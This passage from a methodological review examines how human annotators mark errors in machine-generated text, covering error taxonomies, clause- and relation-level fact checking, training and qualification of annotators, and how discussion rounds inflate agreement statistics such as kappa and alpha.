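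*Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) reports agreement before and after a revision. Two experts checked individual facts in machine-written conclusions about medical evidence. After the first batch, they discussed their disagreements and refined the guide, and kappa and AC1 then rose by about 0.11 to 0.17. But the experts judged only 129 facts for one question and 119 for another. If the facts were split evenly between the two rounds, the standard error of the change in kappa would be roughly 0.14, so chance could explain the rise. The study also cannot separate the effect of the new wording from the effect of the discussion, and it did not measure how many errors the experts found.

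### Replacing the list of types

Sometimes the list of flaw types is the problem. In *Integrated taxonomy of errors in chat-oriented dialogue systems*, Higashinaka, Araki and colleagues (2021) compared three lists they had helped develop for labeling chatbot errors.

One list, based on theory, combined the philosopher Paul Grice's principles of cooperative conversation, such as being truthful and relevant, with the scope of the error, from a single utterance to the world outside the dialogue. Another, based on data, came from more than 1,500 comments by researchers about chatbot errors, which software grouped into clusters. *Improving Taxonomy of Errors in Chat-Oriented Dialogue Systems* (2019), an earlier paper by the same four researchers, reports a kappa of 0.239 for the theory-based list and 0.44 for a revised version of the data-based one. Nobody had measured agreement on the data-based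 list before its revision, so these figures don't show whether the revision improved it.

The integrated list keeps the scopes and adds a distinction between form and content. If a user asks "What do you eat?" and the chatbot replies "I like sports", the error is "Ignore question" because the reply doesn't have the form of an answer. If the user asks whether the chatbot has favorite sweets and it replies only "Yes", the error is "Ignore expectation" because the form is right but the expected content is missing.

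The same annotators applied all three lists to 599 faulty utterances by three Japanese chatbots. The researchers had not used these dialogues to design the integrated list. The table gives a version of Fleiss' kappa that allows several labels per utterance.

| List | Types | Two experts | Ten crowd workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory-based | 16 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Data-based | 13 | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| Integrated | 17 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

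This is unusually good evidence that the choice of types affects agreement, because the annotators and texts stayed the same. The longest list also had the highest agreement, so cutting types is not the only way to raise it. But if the annotators used the integrated list last, practice could account for part of the gain.

Another part of the gain came from a new type, "Wrong information", which covers claims such as Bob Dylan being a member of the Beatles. Without it, annotators had to choose between labels like "No relevance" and "Lack of common sense". The new type made up 57 percent of the labels for one chatbot and well under 1 percent for the other two, so the gain might have been smaller with a different mix of chatbots.

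Some disagreements remained because annotators understood the dialogue differently. After an exchange about death and falling, one chatbot remarked that watermelons don't grow on trees. Some annotators labeled this an abrupt change of topic. Others seem to have sensed a connection but could not see the point of the remark, so they chose "Unclear intention".

The study tested only how people classify errors. The annotators did not have to find the errors themselves, because at least 15 of 30 earlier judges had already rated each utterance inappropriate or possibly inappropriate.

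In *Learning From Free-Text Human Feedback*, Petrak, Moosavi and colleagues (2023) cut the integrated list from 17 types to 10 after applying it to 1,200 dialogues from six collections and finding only 79 errors. They dropped several types that never appeared, merged "Ignore proposal" with "Ignore request", and combined repetition with self-contradiction. They also added a type for misunderstood details of a request and widened "Wrong information" to cover any factual error.

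Nine people with a background in language technology then labeled 600 dialogues, two per dialogue, and the researchers' own labels served as a third set. An automatic filter had selected half of the dialogues because a user's reply resembled a complaint. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha for the error types.

| Dialogues | Original list | Modified list |
|---|---|---|
| Between people, possible complaint | 0.02 | 0.16 |
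| Between people, others | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| With a chatbot, possible complaint | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| With a chatbot, others | 0.39 | 0.40 |

Three of the four gains are negligible. The fourth is probably based on about 20 errors, since the researchers had found errors in only about one in ten dialogues of that kind. The comparison is also indirect, because the annotators used the modified list. The researchers then converted the annotators' labels back to the original list, asking for a fresh judgement only where types had merged.

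Merging error types can't lower raw agreement, because two people who chose the same label before the merger still match afterwards. But it can remove useful information. Higashinaka and colleagues found that self-contradiction accounted for 27 percent of the labels for one of the newer chatbots, and the modified list no longer separates it from repetition. Petrak and colleagues compared the two lists only on agreement, so their comparison doesn't show whether either list helped people notice errors.

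### Judging clause by clause

Researchers can also keep the definitions and change the unit that annotators judge. For *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023), pairs of workers marked errors in 300 machine-written answers. They rarely agreed on exact span boundaries but agreed reasonably well on whether a sentence contained a factual error. The researchers therefore recorded factual errors by sentence, and incoherence, repetition and irrelevance by part of a sentence. These results measure only how well the workers agreed with each other.

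Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023), in *LongEval*, compared clause-level judgments with ratings of whole summaries. They used 120 summaries of about 200 words each, some of science fiction stories and some of biomedical papers. For the whole-summary ratings, three freelancers scored each summary's faithfulness, from 1 to 100 for stories and from 0 to 5 for papers. For the clause judgments, the researchers split sentences at conjunctions and punctuation, and three freelancers decided whether the source supported each piece:

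faithfulness score = supported pieces ÷ all pieces

The researchers converted all scores to a 100-point scale and calculated the standard deviation of the three people's scores for each summary. The table gives the average.

| Summaries | Whole summary | Clause by clause |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| Papers | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| Papers, with less copying from the source | 11.7 | 9.3 |
| Average | 14.0 | 7.8 |

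Some of this drop is arithmetic, because an average over many yes-or-no answers smooths out individual mistakes. Suppose a summary has 20 pieces and each annotator independently gets 10 percent of them wrong. The standard deviation of the score is then close to the figure for stories:

100 × √(0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 20) = 6.7

A small spread in scores doesn't mean that the annotators found the same errors, since two people can reject different pieces and still give the same score. Agreement on individual pieces is more informative, and kappa for this was 0.74 for stories and 0.53 for papers. The whole-summary ratings have no equivalent figure.

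The smoother scores are still useful for comparing systems. Both methods ranked the systems in the same order, and the clause judgments gave a more precise estimate of how well automatic metrics correlate with human scores. For papers, the average uncertainty in that correlation fell from 0.35 to 0.15. But different people supplied the two kinds of judgment, and the whole-summary ratings of stories came from an earlier study, so judging by clause may not account for all of the improvement.

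To test detection separately, Krishna and colleagues planted errors in 50 clauses, by swapping names or adding negations, and mixed in 50 unaltered ones. Freelancers judged 93 percent correctly. Selected readers can evidently judge a clause well when someone points them to it, at least for errors this obvious. But no group looked for the same errors while rating whole summaries, so the test can't show that smaller questions help people find more errors. In a similar recruitment test, Mechanical Turk workers got only 62 percent right, when guessing would give 50 percent, so a narrow question does not by itself make people read the source carefully.

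The researchers also tried highlighting source sentences that seemed relevant to each clause. Accuracy stayed at 92 percent, and the highlights saved time only on the first few clauses of a summary. Annotators said they needed to read the whole source anyway, partly to work out who a pronoun referred to.

Judging every clause is expensive, so the researchers estimated what would happen if each annotator judged a random half. The resulting scores ranked the summaries much as the full scores did (a Kendall correlation of 0.78 to 0.89), though their spread grew by 30 to 40 percent. This worked partly because the summaries of that time contained many errors. If a newer model's summary contains only one unsupported clause, an annotator who judges a random half of the clauses has a 50 percent chance of missing it.

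### One relation at a time

A clause can still mix supported and unsupported facts. Cattan, Roit and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing Factual Inconsistencies in Attributable Text Generation*, developed a method called QASemConsistency, which asks about one relation at a time, such as who did something or when. It has four steps:

1. A parser, which is a model trained for this purpose, takes each verb or event noun in a sentence and writes short question-answer pairs about it. "Mary bought a book yesterday" becomes "Who bought something? Mary", "What did someone buy? A book" and "When did someone buy something? Yesterday".
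2. Annotators check whether the source mentions or implies the person or thing in each answer. If it does not, every pair with that answer automatically counts as unsupported.
3. For the remaining pairs, annotators judge whether the source supports the relation. They may use common knowledge to interpret the source, but not to fill in facts it leaves out.
4. The majority of three annotators decides each label, and the text's score is the share of pairs with support.

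One of the paper's examples is a news report about a man who died in Swansea during a measles epidemic. Tests confirmed that he had measles but did not establish that it killed him, and an inquest was due to open that Tuesday. According to the machine summary, the inquest has already opened, the man died of measles, and a post-mortem failed to show how he caught it. The table shows the 12 pairs in shortened form.

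| Event | Supported | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| died | Who? A man | How? From measles |
| failed | What failed? The post-mortem | To do what? To establish how he got the illness |
| got | Who? The man<br>What? Measles | – |
| opened | – | What? An inquest |
| establish | What didn't establish something? The post-mortem | What didn't it establish? How he got the illness |
| examination | Who? The man | When? To establish how he got the illness<br>Why? To establish how he got the illness |

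Cattan and colleagues give the summary a score of 7 out of 12, but their labels mark only six of the 12 pairs as supported, or 50 percent. They compare the pairs with five claims produced in the style of FActScore, an earlier method for checking biographies. Only one of the five is supported, the claim that a post-mortem took place. The claim "The man died of measles" fails as a whole, although the man did die. The pairs separate his death from its cause, which shows more precisely what is wrong.

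The finer split adds easy truths such as "Who died? A man", which raise the average score. Both methods expose the same mistakes, so the higher score does not mean the summary is better. A project that reports such scores should therefore compare only texts split in the same way.

One of the six unsupported pairs in the example seems to be a parser mistake, because "To establish how he got the illness" cannot answer a question beginning with "When". Four of the six also come from the same error in the summary, its account of what the post-mortem failed to show, so that one error lowers the score several times.

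Fleiss' kappa for the pairs was 0.72 for news summaries, 0.78 for biographies and 0.67 for answers from AI search engines. The news summaries came from CLIFF, a dataset whose original annotators had marked unsupported words with a kappa of only 0.35. This gap overstates the benefit of the small questions, because kappa over words and kappa over pairs measure different things, and the new annotators received training and personal feedback throughout. One agreement can also be counted several times, since deciding that a name is missing from the source can settle several pairs.

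The study also offers some evidence on detection. CLIFF's annotators had found no errors in 20 of the 74 news summaries, but the new annotators found unsupported pairs in 10 of those 20. The researchers checked the 10 and judged that 7 contained errors, 2 were debatable and 1 was a false alarm. The new annotators also flagged every summary that CLIFF's annotators had flagged.

One of the newly found errors was easy to overlook. The source describes talks meant to "sustain" a ceasefire in Syria, while the summary says they were meant to "broker" one. A separate question about the purpose of the talks makes that verb hard to miss. However, seven summaries is a small sample, and the researchers were checking their own annotators' work. Another careful reading without the questions might have found some of the same errors.

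### What small units leave out

Splitting a text removes the connections between its parts. "John missed the train and arrived late" and "John arrived late and missed the train" produce equivalent pairs, although the second sentence reverses cause and effect. Cattan and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses such errors. An annotator using FRANK could mark them as Discourse Link errors. No single pair corresponds to an abrupt scene transition, which SNaC's annotators mark, because the flaw lies between two scenes.

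Context can also change how a single claim is judged. *VISTA* (2025), which presents a method for checking chatbot replies claim by claim, describes replies that earlier annotators had labeled unverifiable but that people could verify once they considered the preceding dialogue.

A summary can mislead even if the source supports every clause. Suppose a trial finds that a drug slightly eases headaches but causes heart attacks. A summary with nine clauses about the headaches and a tenth that mentions "some side effects" would score 100 percent. Naming the wrong drug in one clause would lower the score to 90 percent, and so would misspelling the clinic's name. Krishna and colleagues note that some clauses matter more than others, but they weighted them equally because a fact's importance depends on the field and the reader. They also did not test whether clause-level judgments work for coherence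 or for the choice of content.

If a summary leaves out the heart attacks, annotators have no clause to reject. Researchers can catch omissions by splitting up a list of required content instead. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, the experts checked generated facts against a medical review, and also checked whether the generated text contained the facts in the review's own conclusions. They agreed more on whether required facts were present than on whether generated facts had support. Checking for omissions this way requires a short, trusted statement of what the text should contain, which rarely exists for a blog post or a story.

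Annotators never judge a relation that an automatic splitter misses. The parser that does the splitting in QASemConsistency had an F1 of about 0.76 for verbs and 0.72 for event nouns when compared with human-written question-answer pairs, even though partial matches counted. The parser also leaves adjectives attached to their nouns. If a summary mentions damage to "John's blue car" and the car is red, the whole answer fails, although John's car was damaged.

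People can correct the splitter's output, but they don't all divide a text the same way. The annotators in *VISTA* could add, edit or remove automatically generated claims, and their final lists matched well, with an average F1 of 0.86. Starting from the same list probably helped. For *MedSNIP* (2026), a benchmark for checking medical facts, six annotators independently grouped text into passages to verify. The similarity between two people's groupings ranged from 0.52 to 0.96, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means no better than chance. People who choose their own units may therefore disagree about what to check before they judge whether any of it is true.

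Splitting has no obvious stopping point. Zhang and colleagues automatically divided the summary sentences in two datasets and got about five checkable claims per sentence. They warn that a single verdict on a sentence can hide an error in one of its claims. At that rate, a ten-sentence summary requires about 50 judgments from each annotator.

A project with the resources to ask about each fact separately still needs a few questions about the whole text, such as whether the order of events matches the source and whether anything important is missing. Annotators will probably agree less on these answers than on single facts, but without the questions they have nowhere to record such errors.

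## Worked examples, qualification tests and feedback

Many projects add worked examples to their guide, test annotators before hiring them, or give feedback on the annotators' first attempts. Few studies compare annotators who had this help with those who did not. Clark and colleagues did so in 2021, after finding that crowd workers could not tell GPT-3's writing from people's.

### Three short trainings

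In the original task, each worker read five passages and judged whether a person or a machine had written each one. The researchers then put one of three trainings in front of the same task:

- Instructions told workers to look for repetition and factual mistakes, and warned them that grammar, spelling and style could mislead.
- Examples gave them three practice passages. After each guess, workers saw the right answer and a short explanation of what pointed to it.
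- Comparisons paired each practice passage with one from the other source that had the same opening. Workers picked the machine's version and then saw the same explanations.

The first run had 780 untrained workers, but half of them judged text by the older GPT-2, so the fair comparison is with the other 390. The second run had 1,170 workers, 390 for each type of training. The table averages the results for stories, news articles and recipes. The fourth column is calculated from the paper's other figures, on the basis that people wrote half of the passages.

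| Training | Correct answers | Machine texts caught | Human texts called machine | "Definitely" answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 36% | 35% | 50% |
| Instructions | 52% | 39% | 35% | 49% |
| Examples | 55% | 50% | 39% | 65% |
| Comparisons | 53% | 50% | 45% | 53% |

Only the examples raised overall accuracy significantly, and their gains were not significant for stories, news or recipes separately. The largest gain was for stories, from 48 to 57 percent. Clark and colleagues suggest that the examples corrected a belief that machines can't write creatively.

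Some of the change occurred only because workers became more willing to answer "machine". Workers who had seen comparisons caught about 14 percentage points more of the machine texts than untrained workers did, but they also mislabeled 10 points more of the human texts. An error guide could easily have the same effect. People who have just studied a list of flaws may mark more real flaws and also more flaws that aren't there, so a study that measured only recall would overstate the benefit. The examples also raised confidence much more than accuracy.

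The reasons workers gave are more encouraging, since annotators of fluent text should focus on content. In samples of 150 explanations, the share of points about content rose from 25 to 50 percent after the examples, and the share about form fell from 47 to 33 percent.

However, the workers were judging whether a person or a machine wrote the text, not marking errors. A reader can guess correctly without finding any flaw, or find a real contradiction and guess wrongly because people contradict themselves too. The training was also very short, with at most three practice rounds, so the study is weak evidence about what an hour of practice at marking errors would do. Clark and colleagues still recommend that anyone who has to run a small evaluation with crowd workers give them examples.

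### Practice and feedback

The examples training combined explanations with feedback on each guess, so its small gain could have come from either. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) tested feedback alone. They showed 254 Czech speakers 17 pairs of short passages, with one passage in each pair by a human author and the other by GPT-4o, and asked which one a human wrote. They randomly assigned participants to learn the right answers either after each pair or only at the end. Nobody told participants what to look for.

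People with immediate feedback were right 65.1 percent of the time, compared with 55.4 percent for the others. Their odds of a correct answer rose by about 5 percent with each pair, while the other group did not improve. Because the assignment was random, this is good evidence that people learned from the feedback.

Participants tended to assume that the passage they found easier to read was the human one, and part of what they learned from feedback was to rely less on this bad rule. Their odds of being right were higher when the assumption was true, by a factor of 7.9 without feedback and 3.4 with it. Participants without feedback were also right less than half the time when they felt most certain.

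This kind of feedback is easy to give on authorship judgments, because researchers know who wrote every text. But they can tell annotators about a missed flaw only after someone has found the flaws in the practice texts.

Feedback may also do little if people have no reason to use it. In *Real or Fake Text?* (Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues, 2022), about 240 students read ten-sentence passages one sentence at a time. Each passage began with human writing, and most then switched to machine text. The students tried to stop at the first machine sentence. They earned five points for an exact guess, one point less for every sentence they were late, and nothing if they stopped too early. After each round, they saw which sentences were machine-written.

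The students came from two sections of a course. Students in one section got extra credit for playing for half an hour, regardless of their score. Those in the other got credit in proportion to their points, plus a guide with error types, annotated examples and common pitfalls. Scores in the second section rose with practice (a correlation of 0.42), while those in the first stayed flat (−0.06).

The reward, the guide or the amount of practice could have caused this difference, since students in the second section played an average of 148 rounds and those in the first only 46. Students were grouped by course section, so the two groups may also have differed from the start. Only players who kept going reached the later rounds, so part of the rise could reflect who stayed. The gap between the sections was small in any case, with averages of 2.13 and 1.97 points per round, when random guessing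 would earn 1.31.

In an exit survey, the best predictor of players' scores was whether they said they had read the guide, although the relationship was weak. This doesn't show that the guide worked, because diligent students are more likely both to read a guide and to play carefully.

The reward also led some players to choose the same late sentence every time, which earned points without any reading. Dugan and colleagues removed every run of five or more identical guesses, which affected 61 players. A project that pays annotators for matching gold labels would need similar checks.

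### Learning or selection

A qualification test can improve a project's annotations by selecting better annotators, even if it teaches them nothing. Suppose 100 people apply to mark errors in a text. Twenty of them find 60 percent of the errors and the other 80 find 20 percent, so average recall is 28 percent. A test that admits only the best 20 raises the average to 60 percent. Training that adds ten percentage points to everyone's recall, with no test, would raise the average only to 38 percent.

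Projects usually select and train annotators at the same time. In this example, the annotators would end up finding 70 percent of the errors, but that figure alone would not show that selection produced most of the gain. The SCARECROW and FRANK tests both came with training, so their results have this problem. SNaC's workers got individual feedback as well.

If training improves annotation, it makes sense for a project to spend its money on teaching more people. But if good annotation comes mostly from selecting the right people, the project should test many applicants briefly and keep the few who read well.

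Qualification tests can exclude most candidates. Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2022), in *A Needle in a Haystack*, tested 200 Mechanical Turk workers who already had long records of approved work. The workers studied definitions of six qualities of a summary, such as faithfulness and coherence, with good and bad examples. They restated the instructions in their own words and then gave yes-or-no verdicts on three summaries. Only 26 passed an attention check and made at most one mistake. Those 26 could then rate 40 summaries on how well each captured the important information, and 12 finished. This second stage tested stamina, since workers passed by completing it, whatever ratings they gave.

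The 12 workers were then offered a new task, rating how much the content of two summaries overlapped. The eight who completed it reached an alpha of 0.53, compared with 0.08 for 276 workers who had not gone through the process. Selection probably explains most of this gap, because eight workers from CloudResearch, a commercial recruitment service, reached 0.51 on the same task without the earlier training.

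It is unclear whether the selected workers were also right. On a sample of 50 questions, their scores correlated with experts' scores at 0.03, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from −0.61 to 0.65, which rules out little. GPT-4's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.83, so the expert scores were not arbitrary. Zhang and colleagues conclude that their process produces agreement, but that workers may need further training to be correct.

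People can pass a strict test and still make many mistakes. Kasner and colleagues gave crowd workers a detailed tutorial with examples of individual errors, then tested them on five texts. Of the 230 people who took the test, 50 went on to the main task. Yet fewer than half of the annotations the researchers later checked were fully correct. Five texts may be too few to judge how well someone marks errors, especially if some types of error don't appear in them.

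Experience outside the project is a third possible source of skill. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025), freelancers judged whether people or language models had written 300 magazine and news articles. Four people who rarely used such models, or never used them for writing, did little better than chance. Five who often used them for writing and editing were right on 299 articles by majority vote, without training or feedback.

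Experience alone was not enough, though. One of the five had stood out in a pilot. To find the other four, the researchers recruited ten more people, all professional editors or writers who used language models a lot. Five passed a short test of five difficult articles, and only four of those qualified by reaching 90 percent on the full set of 60. Those 60 articles also served as the selection test, which inflates the results on them. On the 240 later articles, the majority vote was right 239 times, so the skill was clearly real. Nobody knows how much of it came from using language models and how much from already being a good reader.

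Russell and colleagues did not study factual accuracy, because their annotators seldom relied on it. The most common clues were words that language models often use, such as "crucial" and "testament", and predictable sentence patterns. Someone could be nearly perfect at identifying generated text and still overlook an unsupported claim.

The best evidence on people who mark errors comes from translation. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026) had new annotators mark English-to-Russian translations from a 2024 evaluation campaign. In-house evaluators followed almost the same procedure as the original annotators, while professional translators used a new protocol with ten main error types, a five-point severity scale and separate scores for accuracy and fluency.

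| Annotators | Median time per segment | Marked errors per segment |
|---|---|---|
| Original campaign | 34 seconds | 0.65 |
| In-house evaluators | 2.5 minutes | 3.34 |
| Professional translators, new protocol | 6.3 minutes | 4.66 |

The in-house evaluators marked five times as many errors as the original annotators, using nearly the same procedure. Popov and colleagues take this to suggest that the choice of annotators may matter more than the protocol. But the in-house evaluators also worked from a guide with added examples of major and minor errors, and they spent over four times as long on each segment. The examples might have helped them notice more errors, or the evaluators might have taken longer because they were more careful.

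The extra marks may also not all be correct, though some indirect evidence suggests they were meaningful. A severity-weighted count of the errors separated the eight sets of translations into four statistically distinct groups with the original marks, five with the in-house marks and eight with the translators' marks. Random false alarms would not sharpen these differences, but a shared dislike of some translators' style could, so a check of the individual marks would be more convincing.

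Of these studies, only the Czech experiment cleanly separates learning from selection. Clark and colleagues come close, because they did not use their trainings to filter anyone out. But their untrained workers took part in an earlier run, and the researchers rejected about 19 percent of all participants for poor explanations. If the longer tasks drove away less patient workers, the results could also partly reflect selection.

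### How examples can narrow attention

Examples show annotators what a flaw looks like, but annotators may then search mainly for similar ones. Clark and colleagues raise this concern about their own trainings, noting that pointing annotators to particular features "may also restrict their search space", but they did not test for this effect.

In the invented passage about the village library, the library "stayed open throughout" repairs, but in the prompt it had closed. If a guide illustrates contradictions only with mismatched dates, an annotator might check every number in the passage and miss this phrase.

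One of Russell and colleagues' experts shows how a habit of this kind can fail. This expert detected at least 87 percent of the machine articles in the first three experiments, but only 17 percent when the researchers switched to o1-Pro, a newer OpenAI model. Its articles used more contractions and colloquial phrases, and the expert took informality as a sign of a human author. When the researchers told o1-Pro to avoid a list of known clues, the expert caught none. Nobody had trained this expert with examples, so the case shows only the risk of relying on a few familiar signs. Models have changed a great deal since then, and examples from an older model could mislead annotators in the same way.

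The other four experts mostly made up for the failure, because they looked for different things. One noticed that invented people were often called Emily or Sarah, another looked for unnatural-sounding quotations, and another followed the flow of the argument. Russell and colleagues suggest training all experts to recognise most of the clues. This would probably help each expert, but the group might cover a narrower range of clues if everyone ended up looking for the same ones. The same applies to SCARECROW and SNaC, which relied on pooled marks.

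An overall score can hide the fact that examples have narrowed annotators' attention to the types of flaw they illustrate. Suppose a text contains ten flaws, five of illustrated types and five of other types. Before seeing the examples, annotators find 30 percent of each. Afterwards, they find 50 percent of the illustrated types and 20 percent of the others. Their overall recall rises from 30 to 35 percent, and agreement would probably rise too, because more of their marks fall on the same flaws. Only separate scores for the two sets of types would reveal the loss. Even those might not reveal it if the gold labels came from experts who studied the same examples, since the experts could have missed the same flaws.

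### The experiment that is missing

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have randomly assigned annotators to different guides or sets of examples and then scored them on known errors. Recent projects do train their annotators, but usually without a comparison group. For *HalluVerse25*, Abdaljalil, Kurban and Serpedin (2025) gave annotators 45 minutes of training and a protocol with examples. Pairs of annotators then classified false statements, with agreement (kappa) between 0.72 and 0.81. The annotators saw each false sentence next to the true original, so they did not have to find the error, and they might have agreed just as well without the training.

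Comparing published studies can't fill the gap, because many give too little detail about how annotators were prepared. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025, and found that papers often omit whether annotators were trained.

A test of error guides could easily adapt most of the design of *Catch Me if You Search* (2025), which randomly assigned 560 people to different kinds of help from web search, or to none, and had them judge answers that contained no false content, a minor error or a major one. The new test would vary the guide instead of the search help. One group would get only definitions, a second would also get worked examples for half of the flaw types, and a third would get the same material plus feedback on practice texts. All groups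 would spend equal time preparing, so that extra practice could not explain any difference between them.

The test texts should include planted errors, like the contradictions that Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov wrote into stories for *Finding Flawed Fictions*, because researchers know where those errors are. They should also include natural errors confirmed by a separate panel, since planted ones may be easier to spot. Some texts should have no errors, to reveal false alarms. The researchers would report precision and recall separately for flaw types with and without examples.

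The results should include everyone who starts, even people who would fail a qualification test. The researchers could still give such a test beforehand and check afterwards how well it predicted recall. They could then measure selection and learning in the same study.

The number of people needed depends mostly on the size of the effect. Suppose untrained annotators find 30 percent of 20 errors on average, and their underlying ability varies with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The study would need about 50 people per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise to 40 percent, and about 200 per group to have the same chance of detecting a rise to 35 percent.

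## Second rounds, discussion and adjudication

After annotators have labeled a text, many projects have them revisit the cases on which they disagreed, either alone or in discussion. Some projects go on to adjudication, in which the annotators or another judge settle every disagreement so that each case has one final label. Agreement usually rises, often steeply. Showing that the labels have become more correct is harder, and most studies that report a rise in agreement did not test this.

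### Revisiting outlying scores

The best-known second round concerned ratings of whole summaries, with no marked spans. Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020), in *SummEval*, collected scores from 1 to 5 for the coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance of 1,600 news summaries by 16 models. Five crowd workers and three experts scored each summary. In the first round the experts' alpha was 0.41, slightly below the crowd workers' 0.49. The experts then went through their scores again under two rules:

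- If one expert's score was more than 2 points away from another's, and the other two experts were within 1 point of each other, the expert with the outlying score checked it.
- If scores were more than 2 points apart in any other pattern, all three experts examined the case.

The experts could see each other's first scores and discuss contested cases. Their alpha rose to 0.71.

With three people and a five-point scale, only a split of 1, 3 and 5 triggers the second rule. In every other case, the rules send one person back to review their score, and that person can see that two colleagues roughly agree. Fabbri and colleagues acknowledge that this could pull scores toward the first-round average, and they encouraged the experts to remain critical.

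The pull toward the majority matters most when a score depends on noticing an error. If two experts give a summary 5 for consistency and the third gives it 2, the third may be the only one who saw that it names the wrong mayor, yet only the third has to reconsider their score.

An invented example shows why alpha can't detect the damage. Three experts score ten summaries for consistency. All three give six summaries a 5 and two others a 2. For each of the last two, one expert finds a false claim and gives a 2, while the others give a 5. Alpha, calculated from squared differences between scores, is 0.67. It rises to 1 whether the lone expert gives in both times or persuades the others both times, but the data record the two errors only in the second case.

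The crowd workers' scores also suggest that higher agreement doesn't guarantee better judgment. Their alpha was higher than the experts' first-round alpha, but their average scores for each summary had a correlation close to 0 with the experts' averages, so the two groups can't both have judged the same qualities well. Fabbri and colleagues side with the experts, and their examples support this. The experts gave a summary containing the phrase "camera camera camera" 1.7 for fluency and 5 for consistency, while the crowd workers' scores for all four qualities lay between 2.8 and 3.2.

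### Discussing until the scores are close

Two later projects on summaries of product reviews went further and required discussion to continue until ratings were close. Siledar, Nath and colleagues (2024), in *One Prompt To Rule Them All*, had three master's students rate 416 summaries on seven qualities. Whenever two ratings differed by 2 or more points, the students discussed them until all three ratings were within 1 point of each other. Attri, Attri and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Architects and Critics for Multi-Source Opinion Summarization*, applied the same rule to 700 summaries that also drew on product descriptions and specifications. The table gives alpha for three of the qualities and the average of all seven.

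| | Siledar, first round | Siledar, second round | Attri, first round | Attri, second round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| Coherence | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| Specificity | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| Average of seven | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.86 |

The stopping rule would have raised alpha even if the students had settled each case by choosing one of their three scores at random. Attri and colleagues nevertheless write that the improvement validates their evaluation framework.

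The rule in fact sets a minimum for alpha. Once all three ratings are within 1 point, the worst remaining disagreement is two people giving one score and the third giving the next. The variance of three such ratings is 1/3. If ratings across the whole dataset have a variance of 1, and alpha again uses squared differences, then:

lowest possible alpha = 1 − (1/3) ÷ 1 = 0.67

If the three ratings are identical for half the cases, alpha is at least 0.83. Alpha depends on how widely the ratings are spread, but not on whether the raters judged the summaries correctly.

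The rule also seems to have caused the pattern across qualities. In the study by Siledar and colleagues, specificity had the lowest agreement at first and gained the most. The gap between the highest and lowest alpha shrank from 0.30 to 0.13. After the discussion, the students agreed more about specificity than they had at first about faithfulness, even though they could check faithfulness against the reviews.

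Second-round ratings may be better than first-round ones, since discussion lets annotators correct slips and point out evidence. Showing this would require comparing both rounds with known errors, or with ratings from people who took no part in the discussion.

A project can report agreement from before discussion and still publish a single label for each item. For *HalluVerse25*, Abdaljalil and colleagues calculated kappa on the annotators' separate labels before the annotators discussed their differences and agreed on one label per sentence, so the discussion did not affect the reported agreement.

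### Repeating the batches that fail

In *OpinSummEval* (Shen and Wan, 2023), two people rated 1,400 summaries of Yelp reviews on four qualities, one batch at a time. They re-annotated any batch with a kappa below 0.61 in the next round. Between rounds they could raise problems with the guidelines and refine them, but they were strictly forbidden to tell each other which scores to give, "to avoid false agreement". The final kappas ranged from 0.78 to 0.91.

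This is a better safeguard than discussing each score, but the threshold still biases kappa upward. Kappa varies by chance from batch to batch, and the annotators repeat only the batches with low values. Suppose their true kappa stays at 0.60, while batch values vary around it with a standard deviation of 0.10. If they repeat every batch below 0.61 until it passes, the accepted batches will average about 0.69.

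Chance alone would not produce the 0.78 in this example, so the two annotators probably came to apply the guidelines more consistently with each other. But they were rating summaries they had already read, and they may have discussed the difficulties in them between rounds. A new batch, annotated once after the guidelines were final, would have given a clearer measure of their agreement.

### Calibration rounds for "slop"

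Discussion can also come before the main annotation. In a calibration round, annotators label practice texts, compare their labels and agree on how to use the guide. They then label other texts separately, so their agreement depends on whether they can apply what they discussed to new cases.

Shaib and colleagues built a first taxonomy of "slop" from definitions by 19 people with expertise in fields such as writing, linguistics and philosophy. Five copy-editors used it to label the same ten news articles and ten short answers to search queries, then met to compare their labels. They disagreed more about strategy and terms than about which passages were bad. They had to settle whether to record every problem or only the most prominent ones, and whether "fluency" meant natural wording or correct grammar.

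The discussion produced a list of seven labels in three themes:

| Theme | Labels | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Information utility | Density, Relevance | 0.37 |
| Information quality | Factuality, Bias | 0.44 |
| Style quality | Structure, Coherence, Tone | 0.37 |

Density means how much a text conveys for its length. Structure covers repetition and formulaic patterns, and Tone includes wordiness and needlessly complex vocabulary.

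Three of the editors labeled the main set of texts. The alphas in the table measure their agreement after three calibration rounds, based on the whole set of labels each editor gave a document, with partial credit when two sets overlap. For single labels, kappa ranged from 0.01 for Tone to 0.18 for Factuality. Shaib and colleagues consider AC1 more reliable here, and it was 0.75 for Factuality, but that mostly reflects documents where the editors agreed in not applying the label.

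These scores are low given how often the editors marked overlapping text. But overlap doesn't depend on the label, so one editor may have found a sentence vague while another found it irrelevant. Overlap can also overstate agreement, because long spans can overlap without covering the same problem.

We can't tell from the scores alone whether calibration helped, since they come from the finished annotations. They do suggest that much of the disagreement remained after the terms were settled. The editors' scores of 0.37 to 0.44 are well below the 0.80 and 0.86 for product summaries, but the editors weren't required to discuss their labels until they matched. Their scores are therefore a better indication of how closely three new annotators would agree when using the guide.

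### A second reading of marked translations

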